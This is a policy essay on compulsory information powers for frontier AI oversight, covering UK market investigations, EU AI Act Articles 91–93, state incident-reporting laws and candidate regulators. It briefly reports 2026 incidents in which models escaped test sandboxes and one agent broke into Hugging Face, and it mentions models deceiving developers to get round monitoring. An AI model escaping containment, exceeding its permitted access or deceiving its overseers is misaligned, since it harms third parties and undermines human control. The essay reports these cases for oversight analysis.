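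The companies did change their fees, and a quick change may help customers more than an order that takes two years to design. But more than three years after Ofcom began its study, customers were relying on promises that the companies could withdraw. A legislature that wants binding remedies for AI risks should be wary of a system in which one group studies the problem, recommends that another group study it again, and has no say in whether that happens.

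Recommendations can still lead to change. After its study of road fuel, the CMA recommended in 2023 that petrol stations be required to share their prices so that drivers could find the cheapest fuel. The government made regulations requiring this in December 2025, more than two years later. The European Commission's e-commerce inquiry contributed to legislation, separate cases and voluntary changes.

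Companies seem most likely to change voluntarily when they lose little by it or when they expect something worse if they refuse. Microsoft and Amazon had both reasons to make concessions on cloud services. They could offer specific changes to fees and compatibility, and the CMA could still open the investigations it had postponed. An AI developer would have less reason to delay a valuable model by two months because of a report, especially if its rivals did not have to wait.

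### The spread of the tool

By 2025, seven national authorities in Europe had a market investigation tool or a similar power. The table shows when the powers took effect and how authorities had used them by January 2026.

| Country | Year | Markets investigated |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 2003 | At least 21 investigations, in markets such as airports, banking and funerals |
| Greece | 2011 | Construction, press distribution and fuel |
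| Iceland | 2013 | Fuel |
| Germany | 2023 | Wholesale fuel and waste management |
| Italy | 2024 | Air travel, the agricultural supply chain and school publishing |
| Denmark | 2024 | Private insurance |
| Norway | 2025 | None |

Germany adopted its version in Section 32f of its competition act. After a sector inquiry, the Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, can impose remedies if it finds a significant and continuing malfunction of competition. In November 2025 it ordered the Rethmann Group, whose businesses include waste management, to notify it of future mergers. The remedy is modest, but it lets the authority examine small takeovers it might otherwise miss.

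The European Commission considered a similar tool in 2020, mainly because it was worried about digital markets. It dealt with those concerns through the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms, and dropped the broader tool. In January 2024 the European Parliament asked the Commission to reconsider.

Supporters of these tools say they fill a gap in the law, which otherwise offers no remedy when competition is weak but no firm has broken the law. The CMA estimates that its market studies and investigations brought consumers about £1.7 billion a year in benefits between 2022 and 2025, roughly half the benefits of all its work. This self-assessment doesn't separate the effect of binding orders from that of recommendations.

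Opponents object that long investigations are a burden, that companies can't plan if an authority may change the rules for lawful conduct, and that the tools overlap with competition law and industry regulators. For frontier AI, overlap would be a smaller problem wherever no regulator already sets detailed safety rules, but unpredictability could be a larger one. A bank knows roughly what an inquiry into current accounts might require, whereas an AI developer may not know what its next model will be able to do, let alone which safeguards an authority will demand.

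### The dispute over independent panels

Britain may soon abolish the panel. The January 2026 proposals would move the main decisions from independent groups to committees of the CMA's board or their sub-committees. At least half the members deciding a case would be non-executive directors or outside experts. The two-thirds majority and court review would stay.

The government defends the change mainly on grounds of accountability. The CMA's chair and chief executive answer to Parliament for the agency's performance, but the law bars them from taking part in some of its most important decisions. The CMA supports the change and says a board-led system would also be more consistent. It promises further rules to guard against confirmation bias.

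ICLE, which describes itself as a nonpartisan research centre, objects that a single institution would open an investigation, develop the case and decide it. It wants to keep the panel unless the tribunal gains the power to reconsider the merits of a decision as well as its legality.

Companies have an interest in limiting the CMA's power over them, and so do many of the advisers who commented on the plans. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reported concerns that board members would lack time for detailed cases and that politics might influence them. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, wrote that the change could be more significant than the CMA's creation in 2014.

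However, Which? (2026), Britain's main consumer association, also opposes abolishing the panel, although it generally wants the CMA to intervene more. It argues that new decision-makers guard against confirmation bias and that the proposals would increase the risk of political interference. In January 2025 the government had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon UK as part of its push for economic growth. The worry is hard to dismiss as lobbying because a consumer group and business advisers share it.

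The existing tribunal may not be an adequate safeguard either. *Competition Law Forum discussion*, from the British legal research institute BIICL, records that some participants thought judicial review was the underlying problem. Judges defer to the CMA, and a company that wins may only get its case sent back to be decided again.

The cloud case partly supports both sides. The independent group spent nearly two years on a recommendation that the board declined to follow, which is the kind of inefficiency the government wants to remove. But the public could see that people who had studied the evidence closely wanted the CMA to go further. If a committee of the board had run the whole inquiry, the disagreement might have stayed private.

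An AI authority would need this kind of internal challenge because its officials could become attached to their conclusions. A team that had spent a year warning about a model might undervalue evidence that new safeguards worked, and one that had declared the model safe might be slow to admit a mistake. Independent members would help but would be hard to find, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or hope to be hired by one. The BAA litigation shows how a much more distant connection can delay a remedy.

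The reform's future is uncertain. By 30 October 2026 the Department for Business and Trade had not published its response to the consultation, and the Starmer government that proposed the changes had left office.

### A legal standard for AI risk

The CMA favours the government's proposed test of harm to consumers because some practices, such as charging loyal customers more or selling in-app purchases to children, harm consumers even where companies compete. Which? agrees. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association whose members include Amazon and Google, wants the test to require harm to competition that in turn harms consumers.

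None of these tests is right for severe AI risks. If criminals use a model to shut down a power station, the people who lose their electricity are victims, but they aren't the model's consumers, and competition among developers may be excellent. A legislature could write a standard such as this one:

> A feature of the way companies develop, use or supply frontier AI creates a material risk of severe harm to the public, after accounting for existing safeguards.

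A "feature" would be defined as broadly as in a UK market investigation, so it could include lawful or accidental conduct. The statute would have to define severe harm, perhaps as the loss of many lives or a long interruption of an essential service.

The words "creates a material risk" are there because severe harms are often unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that thieves will steal a model this year and use it in an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, but there is a 99% chance that nobody will die. If the authority had to show that the harm itself was more likely than not, it could not act on risks like this. Instead, it should have to show that, more likely than not, the risk exists and is large enough to matter.

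There is some precedent for opening an investigation on the basis of risk alone. Copenhagen Economics notes that Norway's competition authority can open a market investigation when competition is in danger of being significantly restricted.

The word "material" is the weakest part of the draft. "Adverse effect on competition" is vague too, but the CMA can compare prices, profits and switching rates with those in markets that work better. Nobody has a similar benchmark for how often a safe developer's agents should try to leave a test environment. Two reasonable groups could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence about whether the risk was material. The legislature could narrow the disagreement by listing relevant factors, such as how many people might die, whether anyone could stop the harm once it began, and how much a practicable safeguard would reduce it.

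ICLE would probably object that the standard allows too much intervention. It argues that in competition cases a mistaken order usually does more harm than a mistaken failure to act, because markets correct some problems by themselves while a bad order stays in place. This is plausible when the harm is a high price that will attract new competitors, but much less convincing when the harm is a mass-casualty attack, because new competitors cannot undo it.

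### A risk common to every developer

Suppose five developers each test new models for one week before letting staff use them. All five would prefer a month, but each fears losing customers if it waits and the others don't. Nobody has broken a rule, and each company can truthfully say that it follows normal industry practice.

A market investigation tool suits this situation because the authority doesn't have to find anyone at fault. The feature under investigation would be the short testing period and the competition that keeps it short. To find out whether the short testing period matters, the authority could have outside experts test ten older models for a month each. Suppose they find 12 serious weaknesses, and the developers had found only five of them before their staff began using the models. If several of the other seven would have let a model help with a biological weapon, the inquiry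 group could reasonably conclude that the standard was met.

An order requiring every developer to test for at least four weeks would then remove the competitive disadvantage of testing carefully. The companies might not be able to remove it themselves, because an agreement among competitors to delay their products could break competition law.

The proportionality test would still limit the order. If the weaknesses appeared only in the most capable models, the authority would have no good reason to delay the others. If 90% of the weaknesses appeared within two weeks, it would have to justify the last two weeks of testing. A 2024 reform lets the CMA trial certain remedies, and an AI authority could do the same, requiring two weeks of testing from some developers and four from others before settling on a rule.

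The order would also need an early expiry date. The government wants the CMA to review its remedies at least every ten years, while ICLE suggests a shorter cycle, such as five years, for fast-moving digital markets. ICLE cites a 1987 order aimed at high-street travel agents, which was still burdening companies almost 40 years later, after most of their customers had moved online. A rule requiring four weeks of testing could be obsolete in two years, either because automated tests take only a day or because new models need six months of testing.

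However, a shared risk is hard to prove. When every developer takes the same shortcut, officials have no more careful company to compare them with, so they must create the comparison themselves, as with the month-long tests. They would also have to consider foreign developers. If one kept its one-week tests and took the others' customers, the order might move the risk abroad instead of reducing it.

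### A risk confined to one developer

Suppose four of the five developers each let about 20 employees copy the weights of their best model, while the fifth lets 600 people do so, including contractors. Officials can more easily prove that the fifth developer's wider access is a risk because the other four show that tighter security is feasible.

The draft standard covers the fifth developer, since a feature can be the conduct of one company. The airports investigation showed that a remedy can fall mainly on one company that has done nothing unlawful. But badly protected weights, unlike BAA's ownership of the airports, can't safely wait for a careful inquiry. A full investigation would take many months and make four other developers answer questions about a problem they don't have.

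If the law already required developers to protect their weights, an ordinary enforcement case would be faster and would give the company a specific allegation to answer. If it didn't, the authority would need the power to issue temporary orders, for example allowing only 50 named employees to access the weights for 60 days. The company could appeal immediately, but the restriction would stay in force until the tribunal ruled, because a successful appeal could restore access to the 550 people who had lost it, while stolen weights couldn't be recovered even if a prosecution succeeded.

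The authority should have to meet a stricter test to issue such an order than to open an investigation. It might have to show that the danger was urgent and that waiting for a normal decision would probably make the remedy useless. Different officials should then decide whether to make the restriction permanent, since those who imposed it would have the most to lose by admitting it was unnecessary.

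## Information powers already written into AI law

The European Union can question AI developers without extending its competition powers, because its AI Act contains similar ones. The European Commission uses the AI Act's powers through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. California and New York have instead passed laws that require developers to report certain facts without being asked.

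The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must address dangers that include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to a Commission announcement copied in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can ask about these dangers under the Act without connecting them to competition, as it would have to in a sector inquiry.

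### What the Act copied

The main powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission publishes in their current form. Much of their procedure resembles that of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003*, which governs the Commission's competition cases and sector inquiries.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents a developer must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to assess the developer's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends the request.

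Parts of this come almost word for word from Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003. For example, both provisions let a company's lawyers answer on its behalf but leave the company fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

The two laws differ on when the Commission can fine a company for not answering. In competition work, the Commission can send a "simple request", but it can then fine the company only for a false answer, not for failing to reply. To compel a reply, it has to adopt a formal decision. Article 91 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer for failing to comply with a request or for answering it falsely. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, as saying that requests would become mandatory in August 2026.

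The fines differ too. The table shows the maximum for a developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

| | Regulation 1/2003 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a false answer | 1% of turnover (€200 million) | 3% of turnover (€600 million) |
| Breaking the main rules | 10% of turnover (€2 billion) | 3% of turnover (€600 million) |
| Continuing to withhold an answer | 5% of average daily turnover (about €2.7 million a day) | No daily rate |

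The AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to smaller developers. A start-up with €50 million in revenue could therefore be fined up to €15 million for a false answer, compared with a maximum of €500,000 under the competition rules.

Setting the same maximum fine for lies as for other breaches gives companies less reason to lie. Under competition law, a company hiding a serious breach risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover for the breach but only up to 1% for lying about it. An AI developer that lies to hide a minor breach could be fined much more for the lie than for the breach.

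Article 101's lack of a daily penalty rate is a weakness. The article mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set a fine, but doesn't specify how large they may be or expressly let the Commission impose them. A developer that keeps giving incomplete answers may therefore face a single fine at the end of a long procedure rather than a penalty that grows each day.

### Access to the model

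Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office get access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. Competition law has no equivalent, and the British power to require a test makes the company run it.

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check its developer's compliance, but only after finding the developer's answers to its information requests insufficient. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. This second power comes close to a market study, because the Office doesn't need to suspect the developer of breaking any rule. In both cases it must consult a board of representatives from the member states.

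Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also inspect and alter the system's state while using it. An American 6(b) order would probably not cover any of this.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the officials did. Without this power, a developer could read the test questions in its logs and train the next version to pass. But those logs might be the only independent record of a test that went wrong, so officials would need to keep good records of their own.

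### Orders to reduce a risk

If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

This is close to the standard proposed earlier for a market investigation into AI, because the Commission can act on a risk without finding that anyone broke the law. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but the clause on withdrawing a model mentions no evaluation and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the law oddly makes it easier to take a model off the market than to require a better safeguard, though in practice a court would expect good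 reasons for a withdrawal.

Article 93 also applies to one developer at a time. If every developer tested its models too briefly, a British inquiry group could address the problem across the whole market with one order, but the AI Office would have to evaluate each developer's model and send each developer a separate request. The first developer to receive a request would be at a disadvantage until the others received theirs.

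The Commission can instead accept a promise from the developer and make it binding, as it can in competition cases under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003. This may be quicker than a dispute over a fine, but the terms depend partly on what the developer offers.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The equivalent power in competition law requires a risk of damage that is irreparable as well as serious, so the AI power seems easier to use.

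But none of the four articles mentions temporary measures, and the Commission wrote the implementing regulation itself. A developer could argue that the Commission can't give itself a power to block products under an article that only lets it set procedures. A court might have to settle this during an emergency.

### What the Act left out

The AI Act has no equivalent of a sector inquiry, in which the Commission can question customers and suppliers as well as the firms they deal with. Article 91 lets it question only the developer of the model concerned, and only to help assess that developer's compliance. The AI Office can send the same questions to 30 developers, but it can't use Article 91 to question the cloud providers and outside evaluators who might contradict their answers.

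The scientific panel gives the Commission a limited way to request information for purposes other than checking compliance. If the panel shows that it needs certain information for its work, which includes warning of systemic risks, the Commission can request it from a developer. This is probably the best way to ask about a danger that nobody has yet linked to a breach.

Articles 91 to 93 also don't provide for unannounced inspections. In competition cases, officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain documents. With a court's permission, they can also search managers' homes. Inspections are exceptional in sector inquiries, according to Ashurst's *The use of sector inquiries in EU competition law*, but the possibility of one makes it riskier for a company to hide documents.

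Products are an exception when the same company makes both the model and the system built on it, such as a chatbot. For these, Article 75 of the original Act gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, which under EU product law include unannounced on-site inspections. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes amendments that expand the AI Office's powers over these systems and make it their only supervisor. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. However, these powers concern the chatbot and may not help officials inspect the laboratory where its developer is testing a successor.

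Inspections would be less useful for AI than they were for medicines, because much of the evidence about the leading models is in the United States. Officials in Brussels could learn more from remote access to a model, at the level the developer's own employees have, than from a surprise visit to a sales office in Dublin. But that access wouldn't show them what managers wrote to each other about the model. For those messages, the Commission has to rely on what the developer sends or on whistleblowers, who can use the AI Office's reporting tool.

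The competition rules may also change. From July to October 2025, the European Commission consulted on revising them (*Revision of Regulation 1/2003*).

### The first requests

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026, which gave developers a year to adjust. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The Commission said that after August 2026 it would still try these talks first and use its formal powers where talks were not enough. The detailed rules on evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

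Reports disagree about when the first requests went out. The best evidence is Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which dates them to 24 August 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, so he has an interest in presenting the requests as demanding but no obvious reason to get the date wrong. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports this date, reporting in late August that Virkkunen had confirmed the first use of the powers that week, with questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

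By contrast, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, places the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. In them, the Commission asked for more detail about the summer's incidents and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Both dates can be right if the Commission sent a general round of questions in August and specific ones to the two companies later.

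The recipients of the August round are less certain, because the Commission didn't name them. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) puts the number of companies in the dozens. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among more than 30. But according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic could have been among those. The Commission has confirmed that both replied to requests, so both received one at some point, but not necessarily in August.

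The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under the text of the AI Act, ignoring such a request would be risky, though a competition lawyer might take the title to mean that answering was optional. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about how they met their duties on systemic risk.

On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel about incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin (2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In a speech in Dublin five days later, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security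 questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

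If the report is right, it is some of the best evidence so far that voluntary disclosure isn't enough, even from two companies that had publicly admitted to serious incidents. It doesn't show that they were hiding anything, since a company may give officials everything they asked for and still leave out a log they later need. But the AI Office, unlike the CMA in its voluntary review, could follow up with a compulsory request straight away.

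In early December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" from both companies and had so far sent only requests for information. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. By then the FTC was also investigating both companies, so their lawyers had to keep their answers to the two regulators consistent.

Formal proceedings would be slow. The Commission would have to send each company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and let the company's outside lawyers see the evidence. It has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, although steps in the investigation restart that period.

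The AI Office looks reasonably fast by the standards of competition inquiries. It sent its first requests 22 days after it got the power to do so, and about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But 15 weeks after the first requests, the public had learned no facts from the answers. Staffing may be part of the reason. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when Agence Europe reported the figures, before enforcement began.

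### Whether testing is exempt

Any fine over the summer's incidents may depend on whether the AI Act applies to a model that a developer is still testing.

The AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

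Both incidents happened during tests. In the Huxiu article, Zhang Ying of Internet Law Review argues that there is a gap in the law for unreleased models. The duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report serious incidents all seem to apply only once the developer has placed it on the market. Zhang attributes the gap to lawmakers picturing AI models as finished products.

Bloomberg's sources gave the opposing argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 offers some support for this, since it requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The word "development" would mean little if the duty began only after development ended. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced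 models, so at least one duty can start before release.

The Act's preamble leaves the question open. It says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but the same paragraph repeats that models used only for research before release are outside the definition.

The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but this seems a weak basis for applying the Act to an agent that breaks into Hugging Face. Although the agent is acting in the real world, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI intended its models to stay in the sandbox.

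Much depends on which model was involved. Suppose a model escapes from a test in March:

- If the developer released the model in January, the test didn't take place before release, and the exemption is hard to invoke.
- If the developer releases the model in June, it has to comply from then on. It would be difficult to write an honest risk assessment in June that ignored the escape in March, but the AI Office might have had no power to intervene in the meantime.
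- If the developer never releases the model and uses it only for its own research, the exemption is at its strongest.

The last case is the most worrying, because a developer could keep its most dangerous model in the laboratory for years, and the Act might apply to it less than to a weaker model that the developer sells. Lawmakers reasonably didn't want university researchers to file paperwork for every experiment, and some experiments can harm nobody until someone sells the result. But a model that can attack other people's servers can do harm from inside the laboratory.

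According to a Euractiv headline from the summer, linked in the outlet's report on the requests, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. The notification is only weak evidence that OpenAI thought the Act applied. Notifying the Commission takes little effort and failing to do so could lead to a fine, so a cautious lawyer would have recommended it even if they doubted that the Act applied.

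The Commission can ask questions before the dispute is resolved, because to decide whether the exemption applies, it needs to know which model escaped and when its developer released it. A developer could refuse to answer by claiming that its model is exempt, but it would risk a fine if a court later disagreed. The exemption is therefore likely to matter more for penalties and orders than for the first round of questions.

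### Laws that make developers report

A reporting duty requires a developer to inform the authorities when an event specified in the law occurs, even if no official has asked for information. The table compares the main duties in Europe and the United States.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
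| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California's SB 53, for large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
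| The Trump administration's demand | Announced in October 2026; legal basis unclear | Incidents like those that Anthropic disclosed on government websites | Immediately |

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Huxiu notes that this total includes retraining, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting the work into stages. But a fixed threshold could miss a very capable model trained more efficiently. The stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers send reports to California's emergency services office, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

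New York's law will be similar, because its governor and legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's. It creates an AI office in the state's financial regulator and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws could change if Congress overrides state rules on AI.

The administration's demand is the broadest but has the least legal force. Officials can announce what they expect from companies, but they need a statute to punish one that stays silent. Developers may comply anyway because they want government contracts, or because they could face legal action under other laws if an agent enters a government computer. "Immediately" is also less precise than 72 hours, since a developer might take it to mean an hour after an alarm or a week after its lawyers have worked out what happened.

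California requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which neither the chatbot orders nor the AI Act fully covered. But the summaries rely on the developer's own judgement, so a developer that underestimated the risk would send a reassuring summary in good faith.

### What each method misses

The main advantage of a reporting duty is that officials don't need to know what to ask about. In July 2026, for example, no European official could have asked about the Hugging Face breach before learning that it had happened. The duty also produces a continuous record, so a regulator can see whether incidents are becoming more common without starting a new inquiry each time.

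Incident-reporting laws have to define an incident in advance. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model's break-in at another company may therefore not qualify if it injures nobody, depending on how the model behaved.

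The developer's log in the earlier example recorded four break-ins and 60 near misses. If nobody was hurt and no model deceived the developer, the developer might not have to report any of these events to California, but an authority conducting a study could ask for all 64.

Legislators could lower the threshold, but the reports would be much less useful as an alarm. If seven developers each reported 60 near misses a month within 72 hours, officials would receive 420 urgent reports a month and would soon stop treating them as urgent. Near misses are better suited to a quarterly table, where officials can look for patterns across companies.

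An inquiry can also cover the period before an incident. Huxiu reports that, according to outside safety experts, OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let the training continue. Those signs might not have met any law's definition of an incident at the time. Officials investigating the July breach can ask who saw the earlier signs, how they interpreted them and why nobody stopped the training.

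From 2027, California's emergency services office must also publish a combined, anonymised summary of the companies' reports each year. With so few large developers, the office will face the same difficulty as a competition authority that wants to publish an average without revealing which company was the outlier.

An overseer with both powers could use an inquiry to check the incident reports. A developer that has reported no incidents for a year may have had none, may not have looked for them, or may have read the definition narrowly. Officials could ask every developer for the ten unreported events that came closest to the reporting threshold, and why it didn't report them. If one developer listed a break-in at another company and the others listed only blocked attempts, officials could ask for that developer's log next.

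## Which body should hold the power

A competition authority can compel developers to answer questions but has few people who can interpret a model's logs. A technical institute has more of this expertise but depends on developers to give it access. A legislature could instead create a dedicated AI regulator with its own powers and staff, but the regulator might take years to start work.

| Body | Power to compel answers | Technical capacity | Political control |
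|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Yes, from most businesses | A technology office since 2023 | The president appoints the commissioners |
| CMA | Yes, once it opens a market study | About 10 full-time staff on its 2023 AI review | Ministers appoint the board's chair |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Part of a government department |
| US testing centre | None | Budget of up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Part of the Commerce Department, with staff also reporting to the White House |
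| EU AI Office | Yes, and it can test models itself | 40 of its 140 staff on AI safety before enforcement began | Part of the European Commission |

A body with more staff could review evidence faster. A team the size of the one behind the CMA's 2023 review would need about 12 weeks to read the 28,000 transcripts from the test of seven developers described earlier, while 100 people could finish in just over a week.

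### Two institutes without powers

The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It tests leading models before and after release, but only with their developers' agreement. Labour promised before the 2024 election to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but Parliament has not given the institute any power over those companies.

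The American centre's legal position has changed less often than its name. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By the autumn of 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the funding insufficient. He proposed $100 million a year and an end to the bill's cap on hiring "critical technical experts", then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. As of early December there is no sign that the bill has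 become law.

The centre therefore works within a voluntary system. A presidential order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House completed the testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders can't tell what developers have agreed to show, or whether all show the same things.

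The centre has also stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Some of its work may be too sensitive to publish, but an institute that can't compel developers relies heavily on its reputation for getting things right, which is hard to maintain without publishing research.

### Whether a competition authority may study weapons risks

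Suppose the FTC wanted to ask seven developers whether their models could help a novice make a biological weapon, and none of them had misled customers or restricted competition. The FTC's best argument that it could do so would be the wording of Section 6(b), which covers a company's "organization, business, conduct, practices, management" and does not mention deception or competition. Congress exempted certain kinds of business, such as banks, but no topics. It also told the FTC to recommend new laws, which the agency could hardly do well if it could study only conduct that existing laws already covered.

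The FTC could also argue that a company may be responsible for what criminals do with its help. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the agency pursue the hotel group Wyndham for weak computer security after hackers had stolen guests' payment details. A developer that protects its model weights badly makes a similar mistake. But the people harmed in the Wyndham case were the company's own customers, whereas someone who dies in an epidemic may have no connection to the developer.

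A developer would reply that in *Morton Salt* the Supreme Court approved only inquiries within an agency's authority. It could argue that Congress lets the FTC collect information only for its work on competition and consumer protection, since otherwise the agency could investigate the safety of bridges or nuclear reactors. Since 2024 American courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so the FTC's view of its powers would carry less weight.

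The FTC would probably win against a developer that sells its models to the public, because it could connect the question to the company's safety claims and to injuries that consumers can't avoid. Its case would be weaker against a laboratory that sells nothing. Non-profit evaluators might also object, since the FTC Act's definition of a corporation covers only organisations that operate for their own or their members' profit.

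Even if the FTC won the right to ask about a danger, it could do little beyond reporting it unless the danger involved unfair or deceptive conduct.

The case for the CMA is harder to make. In its favour, a market study can examine anything about the supply of goods or services that may harm consumers' interests, and Parliament did not limit those interests to price. Chatbot users know little about developers' tests, but the CMA has examined quality that customers can't see before. After investigating funerals, it recommended in 2020 that governments arrange inspections of funeral directors, partly because bereaved families rarely see how a firm looks after bodies.

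The CMA's general duty is to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, and an English court can overturn a public body's decision if the body used a power for a purpose Parliament didn't intend. The CMA could justify asking whether a shopping agent is safe for its users. To justify questions about biological weapons, it would have to argue that the victims suffered as consumers. That argument is strained, even though nearly everyone is a consumer of something.

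British ministers could partly solve this problem. The Enterprise Act lets them intervene in a UK market investigation on national security grounds, so that the inquiry considers security as well as competition. The CMA would still need to suspect a competition problem before it could open the investigation.

In either country, the legislature could settle the matter by adding severe risks from AI to the list of things the authority may study. Otherwise, an authority that interpreted its powers broadly might spend the first year in court, and developers would have a defensible reason to withhold the most important answers.

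### A regulator for AI

A dedicated regulator could address risks such as biological weapons without having to show how they relate to competition. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out how its powers might grow. At first, developers would notify the government before training a frontier model. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need the regulator's approval before training. The regulator would also inspect the largest data centres, receive reports on how they use their chips, and decide whether a developer could release a high-risk model.

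Requiring permission would give developers a stronger reason to answer the regulator's questions, because each unanswered question would delay them. A company that ignores a 6(b) order faces only a small daily penalty until a court gets involved. Belfield would go further and make access to advanced chips depend on cooperation. He expects frontier governance to concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies, so the regulator would have few to deal with.

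His plan assumes that progress will keep coming mainly from more computing power. If developers found much more efficient methods, a dangerous model might need too few chips for the regulator to notice. He acknowledges that his proposals would then be much less compelling.

American legislators have proposed parts of such a system. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and several colleagues introduced in July 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Neither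 proposal has become law.

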